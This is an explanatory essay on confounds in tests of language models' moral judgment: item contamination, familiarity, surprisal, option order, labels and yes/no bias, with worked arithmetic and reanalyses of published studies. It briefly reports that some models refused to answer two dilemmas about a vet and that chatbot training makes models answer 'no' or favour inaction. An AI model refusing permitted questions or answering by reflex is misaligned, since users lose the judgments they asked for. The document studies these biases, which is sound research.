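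Nobody seems to have published a reply to the study or rerun its items on 2026 models, but some newer work gives reason to expect better results. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made small, morally relevant changes to the ambiguous dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues, for example replacing a gang's hostages with "your family". Most of the changes made the 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, more likely to break a moral rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were between 8 and 12 points. Most models reacted most strongly to an explicit statement of the benefits, while people reacted most strongly to family ties. However, none of the changes should have reversed a clear verdict, so the results don't show whether newer models would notice the mosquito.

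Models can also match people's moral judgments while attributing different motives. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A model that had learned only that whistleblowing is admirable could produce this pattern, although the study wasn't designed to test that explanation.

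Some tests still use published items. At least three of the one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that Wasson and colleagues paired in 2026 are also among Schröder's 30 scenarios: a boy setting traps for stray cats, a man stopping his wife from leaving home, and a student copying answers in an exam. Psychologists published these sentences years ago with average ratings of how wrong people found them. A model that had learned the ratings could put the acts in a consistent order, and so pass a test of transitivity, without judging them. There is no evidence that this happened.

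### New items and edited items

The simplest control is to write new items and keep them off the internet until testing is over. This protection ends once the items are published. The dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues, which Sauter and Schirmer reused, have been public since 2023, so any model trained since then may have been trained on them. A tester who has to use published items can give the model the first half of a sentence and check whether it completes it word for word. An exact match almost certainly means the model has seen the item, but the lack of one proves little, because a model can remember the gist of a dilemma without its wording.

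New wording doesn't help if the situation is an old one. A tester can therefore also edit the items, with some edits that should change the verdict and others that should not. For the dog and pension item, an edit of the first type might be:

(1) A man kicks his dog.

(2) A man copies his late mother's signature to engrave it on her headstone.

Copying the signature is now harmless, so a model that previously chose the forgery should switch to the kick. An edit of the second type, which should leave the verdict unchanged, might move both acts to a Tuesday or, following the templates of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, drop an inessential sentence. The test needs both types. A model that ignores small changes will pass every edit of the second type, as GPT-4o-mini might well have done, and a model that answers erratically will sometimes switch by luck when it should.

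Testers should check with people that their edits have the intended effect. When Schröder and colleagues changed "broke the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information" to "took the hand", people still rated the act as slightly unethical.

How the tester selects the edits also matters. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people made minimal changes to famous logic puzzles so that the solution became trivial, and were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution. This is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate on such a collection is a poor measure of how often models recite answers in general. A tester who wants a rate should write the edits before testing them and keep them all, including those the model handles correctly.

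### Crossing familiarity with wrongness

Edited items reveal recitation, but they don't measure how strongly a model favors a familiar act. Telling the model to ignore familiarity doesn't reliably remove this effect. When Abdallah and colleagues warned models to judge by accuracy rather than popularity, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 48.3%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 42.0% to 37.8%. A better approach is to vary familiarity and wrongness independently, as Lehmann and colleagues did with popularity and size.

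To separate seriousness from familiarity, the tester needs serious and petty wrongs, with familiar and unfamiliar examples of each. Kicking a dog is serious and familiar, while hiding drawing pins in the dog's bed is serious and unfamiliar. Jumping a queue is petty and familiar, and swapping the labels at a jam contest is petty and unfamiliar. The tester then asks which act is worse in two kinds of pair. One sets the kick against the labels, so the worse act is the familiar one, and the other sets the pins against the queue, so the worse act is the unfamiliar one.

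Suppose that, over many such pairs, the model picks the worse act 85% of the time when that act is the familiar one and 55% of the time when it is not. Let m be the moral signal and f the pull of familiarity, both in percentage points. If the two simply add to a chance level of 50, then:

50 + m + f = 85

50 + m − f = 55

Adding the equations gives m = 20, and subtracting them gives f = 15. The worse act's being worse raises the model's rate of picking it 20 points above chance, and familiarity raises or lowers that rate by 15 points. A test that used only familiar cruelties would have given 85% and made the model look much more discerning. With 100 different pairs of each kind and one clear answer per pair, each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points.

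The assumption that the effects add should be checked. In log-odds, the same results imply that the moral signal alone would produce 72% and the familiarity pull alone 68%. These are 22 and 18 points above chance instead of 20 and 15, so the tester should say which scale the figures use. The tester can also use pairs in which both acts are familiar and pairs in which neither is. If the effects add, the model should pick the worse act about 70% of the time in each kind of pair. If it picks the worse act 90% of the time when both are familiar and 50% when neither is, the problem is less a pull towards familiar options than an inability to recognise an unfamiliar wrong.

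Familiarity is harder to measure for acts than for names. Mozafari and colleagues could count a name and its aliases, but there are countless ways to describe kicking a dog. Abdallah and colleagues score familiarity as the negative of the average surprisal per token. This works on any text, but a sentence's score depends on its wording as well as the act it describes, so a clumsy description of a common wrong will score low. Human ratings of how often people have heard of such an act avoid this problem, although people and models don't read the same things. It would be sensible to use two of these measures and keep only the acts on which they agree.

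The effect can also go in the opposite direction. People tend to excuse common wrongs such as speeding, and a model may have learned the excuses along with the examples. In that case, f would be negative in a question about which act is worse.

### Learning what is wrong by exposure

One objection to subtracting the familiarity pull is that people also learn moral norms through exposure. A child learns not to kick the dog because adults repeatedly say so and stories portray people who kick dogs as cruel. If a model condemns kicking dogs more reliably than unusual cruelties because condemnations of it were so common in the training text, the model may have learned a norm in a broadly similar way. Some of the 15 points would then come from moral learning, and subtracting them would understate how well the model has learned moral norms.

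The objection is partly right, which is why f is better described as an effect of familiarity than as an error. But learning a norm normally means being able to apply it to new cases. Someone who has learned from kicks that it is wrong to hurt animals for no reason will also condemn the drawing pins, even if they have never heard of anyone doing that. A model that scores only 55% on unfamiliar cruelties has not generalized the norm very well, however it learned to score 85% on familiar ones. Unusual acts may also make people less certain, so the tester should give the same pairs to a group of people. If their score drops by 5 points and the model's by 30, the way humans learn is a poor explanation for most of the model's drop.

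The tester can also ask the model to rate each act by itself, just as Lehmann and colleagues asked for the length of each river. If the model rates the drawing pins as much worse than jumping the queue but picks the queue when it has to choose, its choice contradicts its ratings, and learning by exposure doesn't explain the contradiction. If the ratings and choices agree, the result is harder to interpret, because familiar wording can affect ratings too, as in the case of the shaved elder.

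## Surprising wording and unlikely events

"A man administers a kick to his dog" describes the same familiar wrong as "A man kicks his dog", but it is a much less likely sentence. Surprisal puts a number on the difference. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token in its context:

S(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and halving a probability adds one bit. Suppose that after "A man kicks his" a model gives "ball" a probability of 1/4, "dog" 1/16 and "cello" 1/4,096. Their surprisals are 2, 4 and 12 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token, so improbable text has high perplexity.

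A sentence can have high surprisal for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. The act may be rare, like playing the cello to a dog, or ordinary but out of place, like ironing a shirt in a library. The wording may also be clumsy. Conversely, some wrong acts are common, such as lying to an employer about being ill. If most of the unusual acts in a test are also the wrong ones, a model that picks the less probable act as "worse" will appear to judge morality well.

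Studies of human moral judgment have faced the same problem. Experiments suggested that intent matters less when people judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones, which some researchers took as evidence that the mind has separate moral systems. However, *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) cites studies that manipulated or controlled for the acts' context, severity, weirdness and target and found no significant difference in the role of intent. Because these studies addressed four factors, they don't show how much weirdness alone contributed.

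### Scoring the text of an option

Surprising wording and unlikely events can bias results most directly when the tester scores the probability of the option's own text. For example, the tester might give the model the prompt "Here is something morally wrong:" and compute how probable each act is as the continuation. Anything that makes the text less probable then lowers its score, even if it has no bearing on how wrong the act is.

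Synonyms lower the score too. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. This surface form competition penalises whichever option has more common phrasings. The forgery in the dog and pension item can be worded in many ways, since the man could fake the signature, copy it or sign in his mother's name, and could claim the pension, collect it or go on drawing it.

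Their correction divides the probability of the option after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt:

corrected score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt)

For the question "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". For the dog and pension item, it could be "Here is something:". The figures below are invented and far too high for whole sentences, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

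| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks his dog | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| A man forges his late mother's signature to claim her pension | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |

The raw score favours the kick by 15 to 1, but the corrected score favours the forgery by more than 3 to 1. This is because the question makes the forgery four times as probable, which lowers its surprisal by 2 bits, but hardly changes the probability of the kick, whose surprisal falls by about a quarter of a bit.

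Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on multiple-choice questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, it gave the best or joint-best score on 62% to 87% of the datasets. The largest GPT-3 model's score rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions. Its score fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the ending of a short scene. Many of the wrong endings there are strange in themselves, and dividing by an option's own probability removes that clue. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) concluded that the benefit may depend on how capable the model is, and cited an earlier test in which a similar correction helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

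Moral tests usually have no accuracy figure to show whether the correction helped, and the result can depend heavily on the neutral prompt. If another neutral prompt gave the forgery a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.001, its corrected score would be 1 and the kick would again score higher. The tester should try several neutral prompts, none of which hints at wrongdoing. Even a stable corrected score measures only how strongly the text is associated with the question. A sentence about a kicked dog may be associated with "morally wrong" simply because the two often appear together.

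A cleaner solution is to score the same text for both options. Holtzman and colleagues did this by reversing cause and effect, so that the model had to continue "It was 3 AM so" with "the bar closed". In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although they are equally good answers. After the reversal, "the bar closed" scored about −12 with either time. For a moral choice, the tester can write "A man kicks his dog. Morally, this is" and compare the probability of "wrong" with its probability after the forgery. The description of the act then affects the score only as context for the verdict. The tester should also add up the probabilities of several words for each verdict, such as "wrong", "bad" and "unacceptable". None of these words should appear in the description of the act. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features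 in Language Models* follows this rule.

### Improbable, impossible and wrong

A tester might hope that a good enough model gives wrong acts a recognisably different kind of improbability from odd ones. Research on simpler distinctions suggests otherwise. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences about possible events with sentences about impossible ones, using 35 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did well when the possible event was also typical, as when a doctor rather than a stamp discovers a cure. The hardest pairs set a possible but odd event against an impossible one whose words fit the topic:

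- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

Every model performed at or below chance on these pairs, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a separate series of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any size or stage of training.

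The study covers only 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs and one type of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can. It measured the probability of text, not the answers models give when asked whether a brake can issue a ticket. But tests that score option text use the same measure. In such a test, a wrong act whose words belong together, such as a nurse stealing morphine, could get a higher probability than a harmless one whose words do not, such as a nurse knitting a cover for the morphine.

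Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammatical wording produces a distinctive surprisal. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". Changing "cold water" to "cold beer" made no significant difference to surprisal. In seven of the eight models, the ungrammatical "water cold" was about as surprising as "cold tears", and in the eighth "cold tears" was more surprising. "Cold laptops" was more surprising than "water cold" in all eight. A high surprisal therefore shows that something is unusual but not what it is. If every unusual sentence in a moral test is also morally wrong, surprisal can look like moral judgement.

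### When the model answers with a label

Surprisal affects the result less directly when the model picks "1" or "2", because both options are already in the prompt and the tester scores only the label. An option's oddness can still affect the choice, but only by changing how the model judges that option.

Models seem to favour probable text when they judge the quality of writing. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that the summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those human experts rated highest. GPT-4 also gave lower marks when the source document was improbable text, which did not affect the experts' marks. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model overrated probable sentences compared with human scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024),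 nearly all the models tested preferred the answer with lower perplexity, which might explain why some of them favour their own answers.

Later studies suggest the effect is smaller. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the difference in log-perplexity between two answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges still favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and others' answers within the least perplexing quarter. The self-preference ratio, which is 1 when there is no bias, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

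All these judges were choosing the better text, so it isn't clear how their bias would carry over to a question about which act is worse. A model that marks down improbable text might pick the improbable act, while one that simply leans towards probable text would pick the probable act.

The most relevant evidence comes from moral ratings. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) uses 17 sentences about good and bad acts, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer medication, each written with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). In the three open models the paper examines in detail, moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98 and hardly followed grammar. In one of these models, moral ratings correlated with perplexity at only −0.15.

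Instead, the same three models rated the grammar of sentences lower when the sentences described bad acts. For example, the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" got −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The effect persisted when the researchers matched perplexity across the levels of grammar, but the larger commercial models they tested did not show it. The results suggest that clumsy wording is a minor concern. They are weaker evidence about unlikely acts, because every version of a sentence described the same act. They also come from ratings of single sentences, not forced choices.

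Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes using the surprisal of the label itself as a measure. The prompt stops just before a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, and the tester records the surprisal of every number on the scale. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the shape of the whole curve shows how firm it is. Entropy, the average surprisal over the scale, summarises that shape:

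H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of rating a after rescaling so that the ratings add up to 1. Suppose a model rates the wrongness of two acts from 1 to 5. Its probabilities are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.90 and 0.05 for the kick, and 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 for the forgery. The most likely rating is 4 for both acts, but the entropy is 0.64 bits for the kick and 2.27 bits for the forgery. The maximum for a five-point scale is 2.32 bits. Asking the model only to choose between the two acts would not reveal this difference.

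Katz tested the idea on tasks with no moral content, using four Qwen2.5 models. On 100 statements, some of which expressed a cause, the best model averaged 77% correct and the smallest 53%. Since 63 of the statements were not causal, always answering "False" would have scored 63%. The method takes few resources and is worth adding to a moral test, but it doesn't control for surprising options, because odd wording in the act can still shift the rating that the curve describes.

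### Controls for surprise

The first control is to cross typicality with wrongness, as with familiarity, but this time with harmless acts included. Sentences that share a frame keep most of the wording constant:

| | Typical | Untypical |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A man walks his dog before work. | A man plays his dog the cello before work. |
| Wrong | A man kicks his dog before work. | A man zips his dog into a suitcase before work. |

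The tester pairs the kick with the cello and the walk with the suitcase, and asks which act in each pair is worse. A model that treats odd acts as bad will do well on the suitcase pair and badly on the cello pair. These examples are very easy, so the test also needs closer cases with milder wrongs, such as forgetting to fill the dog's water bowl.

People, rather than the tested model, should rate how typical each act is, because the results of Cho and colleagues suggest that the model's moral verdict may affect its other ratings. Viewers did something similar for *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, a collection of film clips for moral psychology. They rated how often they had witnessed or heard of each act, so researchers can choose clips by how common the acts are or vary this deliberately.

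The second control is to match the two options on surprisal. For example, if "A man kicks his late mother's terrier to stop its barking" has a surprisal of 46 bits and the forged-signature option has 41, changing "terrier" to "dog" might lower the first to 42. The tester should measure both options after the same opening text, because the surprisal of the second option in a prompt also depends on the first. If the options also have the same number of tokens, they will match on both total and average surprisal. When a model's probabilities are not public, the tester can use another model's, as the study of GPT-4's marks did with GPT-3, though the two models may assign different surprisals to the same text.

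The tester should also report how well surprisal alone predicts the choices. The simplest way is to count how often the model picks the less surprising option. With 400 items, a rate of 52% is within the range expected by chance, while 70% is not. A rate of 30% suggests a confound just as strongly, since it means the model usually picks the more surprising option. A high rate is most informative in pairs where the less surprising act is the worse one, and a low rate in pairs where it is the better one, because a sound moral judge would make the opposite choice in those pairs.

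### When rare acts really are worse

Matching can also remove part of what the tester wants to measure, because people tend not to do things they consider wrong. How common a behaviour is may also affect how acceptable it seems. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, people found a behaviour more acceptable when they read that a larger number of different individuals did it, but the effect was clear only for neutral behaviours.

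If rare acts are often worse than common ones, a set of items matched on commonness consists largely of exceptions to that pattern, such as common lies and eccentric hobbies. A model could do poorly on such a set and still judge most everyday cases well.

A model's probabilities may also already reflect value judgments. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked a model for the average value of something, such as daily hours of television, then for the ideal value, and then for a sample. In 24 of 36 categories the sample fell on the ideal side of the average, where chance would give about 18. If the probabilities of whole sentences also lean toward the ideal, a wrong act is improbable partly because people disapprove of it, and matching the options on surprisal removes some of that disapproval from the measured preference.

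Surprisal does not reliably indicate how often things happen. Models learn from what people write, and people write about cruelty more readily than about uneventful dog walks. A model may therefore assign a higher probability to a sentence about a kicked dog than to one about a man checking his dog's left ear, even if ear checks are more common. Published data need separate columns for surprisal and for people's ratings of how common each event is.

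It makes sense to run both the matched and unmatched items and, as with unfamiliar acts, to compare the model with a group of people. If people's success drops as much as the model's on the matched items, the acts in those items are probably too close in wrongness for the comparison to be informative.

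## Option order, labels and the words yes and no

Two options matched for length, familiarity and surprisal still differ in order and label. A question like "Is this wrong?" also ties each judgment to a particular word, yes or no. These features are unrelated to the acts being judged, so a tester can vary them without rewriting the items. Several published findings about models' moral preferences have turned out to depend on them.

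### The Moral Machine results

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, wrote text versions of the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small chat version of Llama 2 choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The two groups at risk differ in species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The scenarios also vary in whether the car swerves, whether it endangers passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal. GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of the 50,000 scenarios because of the cost.

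The study measures each preference by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is

effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

Both probabilities are averages over the scenarios' other details. If a model spares the young group in 70% of scenarios and the elderly group in 30%, the effect is 0.4. If age makes no difference to its choices, the effect is 0. But the number reflects the influence of age only if everything else, including the position and label of the option, is balanced across young and elderly groups.

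Most of the models tended to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Llama 2 also favoured higher-status people over lower-status ones and passengers over pedestrians, and it slightly favoured men and people breaking the law. Takemoto concluded that the two GPT models came closest to human preferences.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical results. They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly every preference reversed.

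With letters as labels, the model almost always either chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, so the result did not reflect a different view of the elderly. In a sound design, a model that always answers "(B)" shows no preference between the young and the elderly, because (B) spares each group equally often. The researchers therefore checked the scenarios and found that the program that generated them had spread the attributes unevenly over the labels. Choosing Case 1 meant sparing the elderly group in 6,385 of the 8,456 scenarios about age, or 75.5%. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have an effect of 0.245 − 0.755 = −0.51, which looks like a strong preference for the elderly, and one that always answered "(B)" would have an effect of +0.51. The other five main attributes were about as uneven, at roughly three to one. For two of the additional attributes, whether the car swerves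 and whether it spares passengers or pedestrians, each value always had the same label.

This imbalance probably doesn't explain all of the original result. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. If it had favored Case 1 equally in every scenario and had no other tendency, the effect of age would have been only about −0.03.

Oh and Demberg then regenerated the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to appear under either label, and tested eight models. Two small OLMo models chose "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time. Many attributes had close to zero effect on their choices, as expected for models that mostly ignore the content. Larger models showed preferences, though many of these differed from those in the original study. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 in 59% of scenarios and Case 1 in 33%.

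Labels and positions, like surface features, matter most when the preference is weak. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model in the study, the researchers picked about 1,000 scenarios per attribute in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the original prompt with two versions that swapped the contents of the options, one for each set of labels. The model's choice changed in at least one version for 4% of the scenarios about species and 16% of those about number, but for 73% of those about age and 76% of those about gender.

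The researchers' conclusion that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas is stronger than these figures support. Someone who thinks gender is irrelevant to whose life to save has no reason to give the same answer every time. The models are also old now. It is safer to conclude that a single prompt per scenario can't show whether a preference exists.

### Counterbalancing

The standard control is counterbalancing, in which the tester asks each item in both orders and combines the answers. Suppose a model picks the kick over the forgery with probability 0.75 when the kick comes first with the label "1", and 0.45 when it comes second with the label "2". The average, 0.60, gives neither act an advantage from its position or label. The drop of 0.30 measures the combined effect of position and label, and the tester should report it along with the average. A model whose answer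 depends on the order may be indifferent between the acts, or its preference may be too weak to outweigh this effect, and the average can't show which. If a test compares many acts, position and label can also change the ranking built from the choices.

Randomising the order across items, as Oh and Demberg did, takes less compute because each item needs only one prompt. This works for an average over thousands of scenarios, but not for a claim about two particular acts, because each act has appeared in only one position.

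Both methods also make real preferences look weaker. Suppose a model answers by label 80% of the time and otherwise always spares the young. In a balanced test it spares the young in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of scenarios and the old in 40%, so the effect of age is 0.2. An effect near zero in a balanced test can therefore come from a strong preference that a label usually overrides.

Swapping the two acts changes the position and label of each, so the tester can't tell which caused a change in the model's choice. Oh and Demberg also swapped the labels alone, putting "Case 2" before "Case 1". Mistral 7B then chose a different group in only 10% of scenarios, compared with 78% when they swapped the contents and left the labels in their usual order. The researchers infer a preference for a label, but a preference for a position fits these results better, since the model mostly chose the same position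 when its label changed.

Listing "(B)" before "(A)" can itself make a model less accurate. In a simpler test where one option killed the pedestrians and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B was right 98% of the time with "(A)" first and 79% of the time with "(B)" first. A tester who needs only a fair estimate of the preference can avoid this problem by using two prompts that both list "(A)" first, with the acts swapped between them.

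Testers who want to compare models with people have a reason to keep the original format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording, options and rating scales that people had seen, and left position and label biases to supplementary analyses. But the same format can affect people and models differently, so it is better to use the original version for the comparison and a counterbalanced one for any claim about what the model prefers.

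### Answering "no" to opposite questions

Yes-or-no questions are harder to balance because the labels themselves have meanings. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

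A question such as "Would you intervene?" can't establish omission bias, a preference for inaction, on its own because "no" also means doing nothing. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions and found that models had both omission bias and a separate tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. This second bias led most models to reverse their advice when the wording changed.

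404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. On scenarios adapted from Reddit posts, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

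The biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Dolan reports that in a fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. The version before that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on responses from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from only one family of models, and it doesn't identify which part of chatbot training is responsible.

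### Stance and pull

A bias towards "no" could be a preference for the negative verdict, for the word "no" or for the position of that option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these with prompts that vary each one independently. The study uses 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and redistributing money, most of them in the versions that Cheung and colleagues used. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some were run with more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. As with Blumer and colleagues' pairs of numbers, the sample size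 is the number of dilemmas, not the number of trials.

The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer format. For the words "yes" and "no", the pair is "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", both asked about the rule-breaking course. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses this course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then:

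stance z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question with a probability of 0.9 and "yes" to the "oppose" question with a probability of 0.7. Then p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, and the pull is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Both are on a scale from −1 to 1, so the model leans slightly towards the rule-breaking course and strongly towards answering "yes". Asking only the first question would have shown 90% support for the course, and asking only the second would have shown 30%.

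For the dog and pension item, where the kick has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45, the same formulas give a stance of 0.20 and a pull towards the first option of 0.30. The stance is rescaled from the counterbalanced average of 0.60, since 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

### Word, position and verdict

To separate the word from its position, Huang asks each pair in two versions, one listing "yes" before "no" and one listing "no" before "yes". The pull towards the word stays the same when the order changes, while the pull towards a position changes sign. So:

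word = (b with yes first + b with no first) / 2

position = (b with yes first − b with no first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b is −0.91 with "yes" first, which is close to the most extreme value possible and means that the model answers "no" to almost everything. Its tendency to choose the word "no" contributes −0.70, and its tendency to choose the last option contributes −0.21. With "no" first, the two tendencies partly cancel, which implies that b is −0.49.

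Someone with no settled view could consistently answer "no" to both questions, since they neither approve nor oppose, but Huang gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the models' answers. When models can answer in their own words, they nearly always choose one course of action. The pull towards a word largely disappears when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no". And GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet its pull was only −0.03.

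The remaining component is verdict attachment, a pull towards the affirmative verdict, whatever word or position expresses it. To measure it, Huang replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, for example by telling the model to reply "A" for yes or "B" for no. Eight prompts cover every combination of "approve" or "oppose", A or B for yes, and yes or no first. An affirmative answer scores 1 and a negative answer −1. Verdict attachment is the average of the eight scores. The model's stance cancels out because half the prompts ask about approval and half about opposition, and the effects of label and position cancel out too.

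| Configuration (no reasoning) | Apparent yes-no pull | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the usual check of asking a question and its opposite and comparing the answers, because its apparent pull of −0.08 is not reliably different from zero. But its verdict attachment is the largest of all 23 configurations. Together with Luna's stance in the same prompts, this attachment implies that Luna answered about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions affirmatively. For a consistent model, these would add up to 100%. Luna's verdict attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at every reasoning setting, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had a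 similar pattern, with a verdict attachment of 0.26 without reasoning and 0.32 with a low reasoning setting.

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are uncertain because the software couldn't read an answer in 19% of the yes-or-no replies, so only 43% of the planned sets of matched prompts were complete. The model's verdict attachment figure is based on 11 dilemmas.

Oddly, Luna's verdict attachment does not show up in the yes-or-no questions. "Yes" is an affirmative verdict, so a general pull towards affirmative verdicts should appear in the word component. Either an opposite pull towards the word "no" hides it, or it arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. Huang's results don't show which explanation is right.

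The wording of the opposite question also matters. In a supplementary experiment, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions, each asking about one of the two courses. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.38–0.42 to 0.07–0.13, which was not clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. In the two Claude models tested, the pull towards "no" became even stronger. A component measured this way therefore depends on both the model and how the question is asked.

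Labels can also bias the choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pull of less than 0.1 towards either label when the labels were A and B or 1 and 2, but 0.43 when they were a plus and a minus sign. The plus sign seems to carry some of the meaning of "yes". Testers should use at least two pairs of labels and avoid any that suggest approval or disapproval.

Reasoning reduces some of these pulls but not others. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull moved 0.70 closer to zero when the model reasoned first. Luna's apparent pull hardly changed with more reasoning (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, an improvement the simple check would have missed. Testers should also report how much reasoning the model did, because asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of calls.

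### Why settled questions hide the pull

A model with a strong pull towards one answer can look unbiased if the test uses easy items. Huang therefore uses ratings to measure how strongly a model favours one course, since these don't depend on the yes-or-no format. The model rates how acceptable each course is in a separate request, in 24 versions that vary the scale, its direction, the wording and the course. Huang rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the average for the rule-following course from the average for the rule-breaking one. If the rule-following course averages 0.4 and the rule-breaking one 0.7, the rated stance θ is 0.3.

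The formula for the forced choice is then:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how far the answer format shifts the model's stance. The smaller the scale s, the more decisive the model, so when s is small, a slight leaning in the ratings becomes a near-certain choice.

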